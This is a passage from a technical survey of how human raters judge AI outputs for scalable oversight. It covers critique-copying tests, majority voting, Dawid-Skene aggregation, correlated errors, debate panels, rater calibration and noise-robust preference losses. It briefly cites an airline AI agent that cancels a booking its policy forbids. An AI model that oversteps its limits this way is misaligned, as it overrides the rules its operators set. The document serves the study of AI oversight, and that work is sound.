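In the example of the two raters who are right 80% of the time, independent critiques would leave each copying rater 76% accurate, but the two would agree on only 63.5% of answers. That is 24 points lower than with a shared critique, and also lower than with no critique. About 100 answers per group would usually be enough to detect a 24-point gap, even if nobody knew the right answers.

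The test has two weaknesses. First, critiques from similar models may contain the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, in which case raters who copy them would agree in both groups. Human-written critiques would help with this. Second, a gap could appear because one critique mentions a real flaw and the other does not. Fixing this would require critiques that researchers know to be right or wrong.

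Researchers could plant false critiques among true ones and record each rater's verdict before and after reading them. They would compare how often raters correct a wrong verdict after a true critique with how often they abandon a right verdict after a false one. A rater who accepts 80% of critiques regardless of quality would switch verdicts 80% of the time in both cases, provided the critique contradicts their first verdict. A good judge would often correct wrong verdicts but rarely abandon right ones.

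| Measure | Raters copy | Raters judge better |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a shared critique | Higher | Usually higher |
| Agreement with independent critiques | Little or no gain | Usually higher |
| Wrong verdicts corrected after a true critique | Many | Many |
| Right verdicts abandoned after a false critique | Many | Few |

Asking raters for a first verdict may itself change how they behave. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide first. But deciding first doesn't eliminate overreliance, since the freelancers in the confirmation bias experiment gave an initial estimate and still became more confident in wrong AI answers. A control group that gives only a final verdict would show how much the first verdict affects the final one. Raters who know that some critiques are false may also be more suspicious than in normal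 work, so false critiques should be rare.

The comparison of "flawless" answers would also be easy to fix. Once CriticGPT had found a problem in an answer, the researchers could randomly decide whether to show the critique to the second rater. Both groups would then contain the same kind of answer, so the difference between their ratings would be the effect of the critique. Experts would have to check a sample of the answers that raters had marked down to learn whether the critiques improved the ratings. Assigning two raters to each answer in both groups would also show how often raters agree.

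Raters can reach a correct verdict by copying it from a critique. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on scalable oversight checks whether judges reach the right verdict, and that far less of it checks whether they have found the real flaw. They assembled five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts had either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified its errors. Suppose a program has a bug in one line and a critique wrongly objects to another. Two raters who trust the critique will agree and correctly reject the program, but neither will have found the bug. A developer could detect this by asking raters to mark the faulty line, and could do so in ordinary rating work for the small share of items with known errors.

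## Combining several raters

A majority vote is the usual way to turn several raters' answers into one. Its theory dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved that larger groups make better decisions under two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters must err independently. With an odd number n of raters who are each right with probability p,

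$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each rater is right 84% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time with three raters, 97% with five and 98% with seven.

Voting helps more when a question has several parts and every part must be right. With five parts and one such rater on each, the whole answer is right only 42% of the time. Using three raters per part raises this to 70% but takes 15 judgements instead of 5, and using five per part raises it to 85% but takes 25. A developer can reduce the work by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. The verdicts stay the same, and reaching 70% takes about 11 judgements on average instead of 15.

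Majority voting can also lower accuracy when raters differ in ability. Adding two raters who are right 70% of the time to one who is right 90% of the time lowers accuracy to 87%, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the stronger one. Weighting each vote by ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the rater's accuracy, fixes this. The strong rater gets a weight of 2.2 and the others get 0.85 each, so the two weaker raters can't overrule the strong one. Two raters at 80% could, since their weights add up to 2.8, and when they both disagree with the strong rater, they are more likely to be correct.

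### Weighting votes without an answer key

These weights depend on each rater's accuracy, and developers usually don't know the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where a patient's true condition may never be known. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates in turn:

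1. Guess the right answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the guesses to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, until the numbers settle.

The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can tell a rater who flags too much from a careless one. A simpler version with one accuracy per rater is enough to show how the method works. In this example, raters A, B and C have each marked 200 answers as sound or flawed, and about half are sound.

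| Who disagrees with the other two | Answers | Chance the majority is right, first pass | Chance the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 107 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| A | 17 | 64% | 33% |
| B | 29 | 86% | 92% |
| C | 47 | 95% | 97% |

Judged against the majority, A is right 91.5% of the time, B 85.5% and C 76.5%. After many passes the estimates settle at 95%, 80% and 70%, and A's judgment is used on the 17 answers where B and C outvoted A. This happens because A agrees with B on 77% of answers and with C on 68%, while B and C agree with each other on only 62%. If errors are independent, the rater the others agree with most is the most accurate. Following A then gives the right judgment 95% of the time, compared with 92% for following the majority.

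In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out that the standard calculation often gives an estimate that a rater always or never makes a certain error, which is rarely plausible. Their software starts from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time, which has about as much weight as eight ratings. This keeps the estimates away from the extremes. It also favours the solution in which raters are mostly right over the mirror-image solution in which they are mostly wrong, although both fit the votes equally well.

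A further extension, GLAD, accounts for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability that a rater with ability α is right about an item of easiness β as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A negative β would describe an item that able raters tend to get wrong. But reversing both the sign of β and the right answer leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so such items can't be identified from the votes.

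### The ceiling from shared error

Now suppose the raters are all wrong on the same 10% of items and make independent mistakes on the rest, and each is still right on 84% of items overall.

| Number of raters | Majority is right if all errors are independent | Majority is right if everyone errs on the same 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 89% |
| 5 | 97% | 89.8% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

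Adding more raters cannot raise the accuracy of the vote above 90%. Two of these raters agree on 89% of items, compared with 73% if all their errors were independent, so judging by agreement makes the panel that gains less from voting look more reliable.

The Dawid-Skene method does not fix this, and it overestimates the accuracy of raters who share the error. For example, four out of five raters might have this blind spot while the fifth does not and is therefore right 93% of the time. On items in the blind spot, the method takes the four matching answers as the truth and counts the fifth rater's correct answers as errors. It therefore estimates the fifth rater's accuracy at about 85% and the others' at about 94%.

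The Dawid-Skene method can do worse than a majority vote when raters' errors are correlated. Suppose five raters are each right 80% of the time, but two of them always give the same answer because they rely on the same source. A majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Dawid-Skene assumes that raters err independently, so it can fit the pair's perfect agreement only by estimating that both are always right. It therefore repeats the pair's answer on every item and is right 80% of the time.

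Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that link even secret votes, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and a hot or noisy room. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when jurors share evidence, the accuracy of a large jury approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. In a later theorem described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the limit is the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side. A majority vote is therefore no more accurate than a single rater when raters are certain of some items and guess at random on the rest.

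If only some raters share an error, their votes may reveal it. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) modeled judges' votes with a term for each pair that measures how much the two agree for reasons other than the right answer. They tested the method on six AI judges, which tend to share mistakes because they share training data. The method was right on 90% of questions about relevance, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumes the judges err independently. The figures were 79% and 72% for toxicity, and 68% and 61% for summaries. For toxicity, however, the "right" answer was whatever at least half of the human annotators had said.

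Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct an example in which three votes imply a 96.8% chance of "yes" under independence, but the true chance is 3.8%. The example is rather contrived, since two of the three judges are usually wrong and this pattern of votes occurs about once in 400 items. In a more worrying theorem of theirs, every judge is better than chance, but on some items nearly all of them give the wrong answer together. A method that assumes independence then keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong, however many judges it has.

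Combining raters doesn't correct an error they all make, because a unanimous wrong vote looks the same as a unanimous right one. A set of items with known answers helps to some extent. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, started its Dawid-Skene analysis of two AI classifiers from 400 human labels. If such a set includes items that every rater gets wrong, it shows how common these errors are, but not which of the remaining items have them. The questions that most need scalable oversight may have no known answers to start from.

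### What panels have achieved

In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts checked the software written by each of three AI agents against 365 requirements. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. All three then discussed the work until they agreed on every requirement, and this consensus served as the best available estimate of the truth. For an agent called GPT-Pilot, the experts' original answers differed from the consensus 9.0%, 12.6% and 23.8% of the time, while their majority vote differed 6.0% of the time.

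If the three experts had erred independently, the majority would have been wrong 5.7% of the time, so this looks like a near-perfect case for voting. But their true errors were probably more alike than these figures suggest, because the consensus came from the same three people. A mistake that all three made would count as an error only if the discussion exposed it, and two experts who agreed may sometimes have persuaded the third.

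For small panels, Zhuge and colleagues recommend discussion over hiring more experts. The first round took 58 hours, or about 19 per person, and the discussion took another 28.5. One and a half more experts would have needed about the same time as the discussion, and the study doesn't show which would have been the better use of those hours.

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people who all saw the same AI-selected evidence gained less from voting than they would have if their errors had been independent. On the difficult sentences, the majority of about six people was nine percentage points more accurate than one person. With independent errors, even five people would have gained about 15 points.

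When raters give scores instead of verdicts, developers usually average them. Reliability, roughly the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels, rises with the number of raters k according to the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, reported a reliability of 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the mean of two, as the formula predicts. *PainterBench* (2026) applies the formula to creativity ratings of drawings, where a reliability of 0.39 for one rater implies 0.84 for the mean of eight. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice had single-rater reliabilities between 0.087 and 0.295. By the same formula, a panel would need 8 to 32 such psychiatrists to reach 0.75, and its average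 would still mix contradictory clinical standards.

An average of two raters' scores also depends on which two raters are chosen. All four audiologists in the study scored the AI's consultations above those of human professionals, by between 0.64 and 2.34 points on a five-point scale. The rater with the largest gap scored only consultations in Chinese. Leaving that rater out cut the AI's lead in Chinese from 1.75 points to about 1.3.

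### More raters or more items

A developer who can afford 3,000 judgements could collect one on each of 3,000 items or three on each of 1,000. If the aim is to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer one model to another, the first is better. With n items and k raters per item, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{nk}$$

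where the first σ² measures how much items differ and the second how much raters differ on the same item. The budget fixes nk, and with it the second term. The first term shrinks only if n grows.

Experiments on existing ratings mostly favor rating more items once over rating fewer items several times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading labels across items with concentrating them at 15 budget levels. Spreading them did better at every level, and the difference was significant at 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped predict the rest of the panel's ratings, but each helped less than the one before. On one dataset of emotional speech, the first extra label improved a standard measure of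 prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

The formula leaves out raters' habits. If the same ten people rate everything, their shared leniency or strictness stays in the average however many items they see. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking each rater's habits into account raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. The best number of raters also depends on the measure. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more items were better for counting which of two models wins more often, but more raters per item were better for measuring how far each model's scores fall from people's. Even with 1,000 items, one measure of that distance needed at least 25 raters per item to tell two models apart.

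Training data raise a different problem, because a model can learn wrong labels. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The noisier the labels, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of adding new ones. Developers can also vary the number of labels per item. With simulated labellers, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) collected labels for each image only until confidence in its label reached a set level, which let the same budget cover roughly 23% to 50% more images.

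A project can also spend its money on better raters. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. These boundaries depend on the assumed prices, but the pattern suggests that a small project should not automatically spend everything on a few good labels.

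Much of this evidence concerns averages and training sets. Scalable oversight sometimes requires settling a single question, such as whether one program is safe to run, and then the money can only go to more raters, not more items. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of image labels, found clear diminishing returns beyond six to eight raters. In its simulations, adding raters from an opposing school of thought lowered the measured consensus.

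### Outvoted minorities

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a right answer. If 40% of people hold a legitimate minority view and a developer asks one random person about each item, 40% of the labels will reflect that view. If the developer instead takes the majority vote of 101 random people on each item, only about 2% will. Larger panels identify the majority view more reliably, so fewer of their labels reflect the minority view.

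The Dawid-Skene method would do further damage by treating the minority's answers as errors and then giving those raters less weight on every question, including questions of fact on which they might be more accurate than the majority. This is a gradual version of filtering out inconsistent raters, but it may penalize raters who are perfectly consistent.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that the type of task should determine whether developers resolve disagreement between raters. If the answer can be read directly from the material, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is noise and developers should resolve it. If raters have to interpret an ambiguous image, or draw on their own beliefs to identify sexist language, developers should keep the full spread of answers. Kraus and Kroll warn against pursuing agreement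 for its own sake, citing a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The scheme is useful for ordinary labelling but fits scalable oversight less well, because a security flaw can take a lot of interpretation to find and still be a matter of fact. A more useful test for oversight is whether further evidence could settle the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the problem is often an ambiguous question, so voters may be answering different questions. Two judges who disagree on whether an answer is "good" might agree that it is accurate and blunt. Separate votes on accuracy and tone would preserve that agreement.

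### Panels for debates and critiques

The easiest way to add voting to debate is to have several judges read the same transcript, but Dietrich and List's limit applies to this design. In the debates about science-fiction stories, judges were right 84% of the time, and in 46% of their mistakes the honest debater had left out something important. If those transcripts, about 7% of the total, would mislead any judge, five judges voting on one transcript would be right about 92% of the time. Five separate debates with one judge each could reach 97% if the new debaters did not leave out the same things. Extra debates between AI systems take little human time, so giving each judge a fresh debate seems better. When raters read critiques instead of debates, the equivalent is to give each rater a different critique.

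Zhuge and colleagues' procedure suggests a way to use discussion without losing the benefits of independence. Their experts first judged alone, then showed each other evidence, then agreed on an answer. Judging alone first matters because discussion gives everyone the same information, which can correct mistakes but also makes the remaining ones more alike. In a debate protocol, judges could likewise vote privately first, and a clear majority would settle the question. If the vote was close, the judges on each side would name the passage that had decided their vote, the debaters would respond to those passages, and the judges would vote again. Both rounds of votes should be recorded, because a panel that moves from a three-to-two split to unanimity has either found an error or given in to someone persuasive.

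Weighting the judges would be harder. The Dawid-Skene method can estimate a judge's accuracy only if other people judge some of the same debates, and in the experiment on mirror life and supersonic aircraft each person judged only one debate. A developer with a permanent panel could collect enough verdicts, but should check the weights against the judges' accuracy on questions with known answers before relying on them. Otherwise the judges who fall for the same arguments as their colleagues might get the most weight.

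The proofs would also need changes. Doubly-efficient debate already polls many people, but to check a debater's estimate of how opinion divides, and a majority vote discards that information. Voting fits more easily into the protocols that spot-check a fixed human answer, although mistakes shared across the panel still count towards the fraction of wrong answers the proof allows.

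## Training and calibrating raters

Besides combining raters' verdicts by voting, developers can try to improve the verdicts themselves, which they often call calibration. The word has two meanings. In annotation projects, calibrating raters means bringing them to a common standard, so that two people give the same answer the same score. In forecasting, a person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A team can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. For example, raters who have all learned to reward long answers share a standard, but they may be 95% sure of verdicts that are right 60% of the time.

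### Screening tests and gold questions

The simplest way to get a common standard is to choose raters who already share it. Developers can give applicants a screening test. They can also mix questions with known answers, called gold questions, into the ordinary work and drop raters who miss too many.

Short tests often fail good raters and pass weak ones. Suppose a developer wants raters who are right 84% of the time, and tests candidates on ten gold questions with a pass mark of eight. A candidate who is right exactly 84% of the time would fail 21% of the time, and one who is right only 70% of the time would pass 38% of the time. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 39, these figures fall to 9% and 14%.

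Screening also does little when the disagreement doesn't come from a few bad raters. Kraus and Kroll asked 86 people whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. Everyone saw an example and a practice question first, and six people failed a control question. Agreement among the remaining 80 was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. The questions were probably harder than usual, though, since two automatic classifiers had disagreed on all of them.

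Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians who graded chatbot answers unusually, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed more often when the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%) or only the medicine was uncertain (13.4%). Adding context to the question may therefore help more than replacing raters, but nobody tested this directly, and the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

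### Rubrics, practice rounds and discussion

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with examples of what earns each score. Projects usually develop one by trial and error. In the process that *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes, several people label the same documents, measure their agreement and revise the guidelines. Newcomers then practise on items with known answers. If they do badly, the paper recommends improving the guidelines rather than retraining the newcomers.

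Practice rounds can be small. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters independently score the same ten AI responses from 0 to 3 and discuss any scores that differ by two points or more. They also look for habits, such as always scoring one criterion too low. This second check matters because a constant one-point difference would never trigger a discussion.

Raters can disagree even when they use the same written criteria. Two experts who checked AI answers against the rubrics in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, agreed with a kappa of 0.589. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) found that simple rewording could probably resolve some disagreements between its two annotators, but that other criteria were too underspecified for simple rewording to be enough.

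Raters can discuss the items they still disagree on. For *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, three researchers scored 150 chatbot answers about eye problems caused by brain disease. They met when their scores differed by at least two points, and a fourth expert decided if they couldn't agree. The researchers sensibly calculated agreement from their scores from before any discussion, because agreement after a discussion that has to end in a single score is weak evidence of how reliable the raters are.

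The Delphi method is a more structured form of discussion in which participants answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds. In *Responsible use of large language models*, journal editors used the method to agree on rules for AI in publishing, partly to limit the influence of dominant individuals. AI researchers sometimes use the name for separate ratings followed by an ordinary meeting, where participants are no longer anonymous. The annotators in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) held such a meeting after rating the difficulty of test questions. They traced their disagreements to misread words, gaps in knowledge, cultural differences and a few scores they could not explain.

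Discussion does not always improve judgement. Carro and colleagues had people judge an AI debate individually and then discuss it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. The judges' accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Four recent projects measured agreement before and after some form of training. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had seven graduate students in clinical fields assess chatbot responses to counselling messages before and after a workshop. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two annotators, who met once to discuss the criteria, judge how AI agents handled customer requests. Raters for *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) scored AI-written summaries of product reviews in two rounds.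 Annotators for *DeliChess* (2026) labelled remarks from group discussions of chess puzzles, which is a similar skill to judging AI outputs.

| Source | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues | Match with experts' answers | Not compared here | Up by 0.8 to 7.8 points for six of the seven |
| Im | Agreement between two annotators | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.86 |
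| *DeliChess* | Match with reference answers | 65.4% | 92.3% |

The largest gain, in *DeliChess*, is the least informative because the annotators revised their labels after seeing the reference answers. The paper warns against treating the 92.3% as independent agreement. Im's annotators still had a kappa of only 0.306 after their meeting, which implies that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance.

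Badawi and colleagues used different items in the second round, dropped the seventh reviewer and had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may come from easier items or practice. The three experts who wrote the reference answers had also designed the criteria and the training material, so the gain suggests that reviewers learned the experts' standard but isn't evidence that the standard was right. Training, including the manual, expert calibration, onboarding and workshops, cost $4,000 of the $10,528 that the project spent on human evaluation.

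Testing a rubric on people who missed the meetings is also useful. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, revised its guideline until agreement was stable, then gave it to two annotators who had not helped develop it. Their agreement was 0.9 and 0.78 on the two scales, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. This suggests that the new annotators could learn the standard from the guideline itself.

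### Better judgement or a narrower question

Raters often agree more on simpler questions. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five raters judged whether AI answers were sycophantic, meaning that they told users what they wanted to hear. The raters agreed moderately on whether an answer was sycophantic (average kappa 0.58) but poorly on how sycophantic it was. They were not independent of the author, so the exact figure warrants some caution. CriticGPT's contractors likewise agreed more about known bugs than about comprehensiveness.

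A narrower question can raise agreement while making the verdicts worse. Suppose raters judge whether a legal memo is good, and each is right 75% of the time with independent errors. Two raters then agree on 62.5% of memos. The developer instead asks whether the memo cites a relevant case, which each rater answers correctly 97% of the time, and agreement rises to 94%. But if the correct answers to the two questions match on only 70% of memos, each rater's verdict is right about quality 69% of the time, and the accuracy of a five-rater majority vote falls from 90% to 70%.

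In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with overall judgements by 51 lawyers. They instructed an AI model to produce legal work at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three outputs with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score. On about three-quarters of the rubric criteria, outputs of different quality received the same score. Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics may leave out qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgement, which experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to list in advance.

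However, the better outputs were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after regenerating the weaker output to reverse which output was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that applies to all the comparisons, about 56% would match the intended order without the effect of length, which is close to the figure for rubrics. The lawyers may have been rewarding length for its own sake, or the longer work may have been better because it covered more exceptions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the outputs' quality the rubrics missed. Unlike a bare preference, a rubric also shows why one output scored higher.

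Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy among AI judges. Rewriting the most disputed parts of a rubric raised the judges' alpha by 0.069 on a set of news summaries, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. A good test of training for human raters would compare a trained group with an untrained one on work whose quality researchers had established without using the rubric. If training improves judgement, it should raise accuracy as well as agreement.

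### Differences that training should preserve

Training can also remove stable differences between raters that should count. If the three psychiatrists had accepted a single rule about when a chatbot must say it is an AI, their scores would have agreed more, but the developer would not have learned that clinicians hold different standards. Kraus and Kroll warn that rigid rules can suppress the ordinary understanding people bring to a task. They treated the low agreement in their own survey as information about users rather than as a failure of training.

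Some tasks have a standard to meet. In one of Im's examples, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. A rater may find the policy harsh, but whether the agent broke it is a question of fact. Im's annotators judged whether the agent complied with the policy separately from whether it handled the task correctly. By separating these questions, a developer can train raters to apply a rule without telling them what to think of it.

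Training is riskier when experts may be wrong about the standard. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, from fuzzy ones, which do not. People do some fuzzy tasks easily, such as judging whether a photo contains a bus, but on others their judgement is systematically flawed. For example, 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. A gold question from that period might have screened out the few physicists who were right. Gold questions and expert rubrics are therefore least reliable on the hard research questions for which developers most need scalable oversight.

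A reasonable compromise is to train raters on facts and on what each criterion means, but not on how much each criterion matters, unless the developer has openly chosen a policy on this.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

A rater's confidence can help a developer decide which verdicts to trust. To check it, researchers group verdicts by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

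$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) used this measure to study people making decisions with AI. A judge can have a low error and still state confidence levels that are uninformative. This judge is right 71% of the time overall, so stating 71% every time would bring the error to zero without showing which verdicts to check.

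The formula for weighting votes can use a rater's stated confidence in place of known accuracy. Suppose one rater is 95% sure of A and two others are each 65% sure of B. The first rater's vote has a weight of 2.9 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.2, so A wins. But if the first rater is right only 75% of the time when claiming 95%, the correct weight for that vote is 1.1, and B should win narrowly.

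A developer can also accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a second rater. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for AI judges, in which people review the uncertain cases. For the judge in the table, the developer would accept the 60 verdicts given at 90% confidence. Fifteen of those are wrong, so more than half of the judge's 29 errors would go unreviewed. If the stated confidence had been accurate, only six of the 60 would have been wrong.

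Evidence on how well calibrated people are when they judge AI outputs is mixed. The judges in the science-fiction debates were fairly well calibrated except when nearly certain. Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence after a debate from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were right. The 27.6% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time, so the rest must have been right about 56% of the time. Confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but the judges were not asked for probabilities, so these figures do not give a calibration error.

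Weighting votes by this confidence made the group verdict right 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a simple majority. That is a difference of two groups out of 72, and weighting had the same advantage before anyone read the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident human judges were right less than half the time. Confidence can also mislead when people research an AI system's answer, as it did for the freelancers who grew surer of wrong answers.

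Developers should check raters' stated confidence against gold questions, whose answers are already known, before using it. If verdicts given at 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the developer can treat them as 75% likely to be right. Estimating this accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 290 verdicts given at 90% confidence. The estimate may no longer hold if the AI systems become more persuasive.

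Matters of taste have no right answer against which to check a rater's confidence. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes calibrating AI judges to the distribution of human preferences instead. Human raters could likewise estimate what share of people would prefer each response, and a developer could check their estimates with a poll.

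## Modelling label noise when training on preferences

Training raters and voting both take more human time. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons with one label each cannot hold a vote on them, but can change how much each label influences training. Most such methods start from a flip model, in which every recorded preference has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the true one.

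### A loss that cancels random flips

Let L_A be the usual training loss when the label says that A is better, and L_B the loss if the label said B instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed replacing L_A with

$$\hat{L}_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_A - \varepsilon\,L_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and L_B with the same formula with A and B swapped. Suppose A really is better. The label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

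$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\varepsilon)L_A - \varepsilon L_B\right] + \varepsilon\left[(1-\varepsilon)L_B - \varepsilon L_A\right]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_A = L_A$$

The L_B terms cancel, and the remaining fraction equals 1. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss that correct labels would have given. For example, if the flip rate is 16% and the model scores A two points above B, L_A is 0.13 and L_B is 2.13. The corrected loss is −0.34 when the label is right and 2.60 when it is wrong. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to 0.13, which equals L_A.

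Chowdhury and colleagues designed this correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely training has made it. The correction also works for reward models.

### What flips cost in extra labels

If a label counts as +1 when it favours A and −1 when it favours B, flipping labels with probability ε multiplies their average by 1 − 2ε without reducing their scatter. A signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1−2ε)². Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound that grows at the same rate.

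If two raters make independent errors at rate ε, their agreement rate is A = (1−ε)² + ε², which rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

A developer needs about 2.2 times as many labels as with perfect raters when agreement is 73%, and about 3.8 times as many when it is 63%. For judgements of persuasiveness, where two raters agreed 56% of the time, the developer needs 8.3 times as many.

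These factors are upper limits, because they assume that every disagreement comes from a flip. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some disagreement over close pairs, and the corrected loss does not remove it. In principle, pairs with a clearly better response can help distinguish the two sources of disagreement. With a flip rate of 16%, no response should get more than 84% of the votes, however obviously better it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, which would mean 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels, an affordable increase for a large project.

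### Label smoothing shrinks the scores further

Label smoothing is an older and simpler remedy. It trains on (1−ε)L_A + εL_B, so the model never treats a label as certain. The formula differs from the corrected loss mainly in one sign, but the effect is nearly the opposite. Suppose 95% of people would prefer A if nobody made mistakes, and 16% of labels are flipped. With unlimited labels for this pair, the three losses would lead to these results:

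| Loss | Predicted preference for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81% | 1.4 |
| Label smoothing | 71% | 0.9 |
| Corrected | 95% | 2.9 |

Flips move the recorded share towards 50%, and smoothing moves it further. Only the corrected loss reverses this shift. But all three results still favour A, so with enough data, uniform flips make a reward model less confident without changing which response it ranks higher.

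A network large enough to memorise its training pairs can keep lowering the corrected loss indefinitely by widening the score gap on every pair in the direction of its label, including the flipped ones. This weakness does not show in the loss's average. Smoothing is the wrong correction for flips, but it limits overconfidence because it stops rewarding wider gaps once the model gives the label a probability of 84%.

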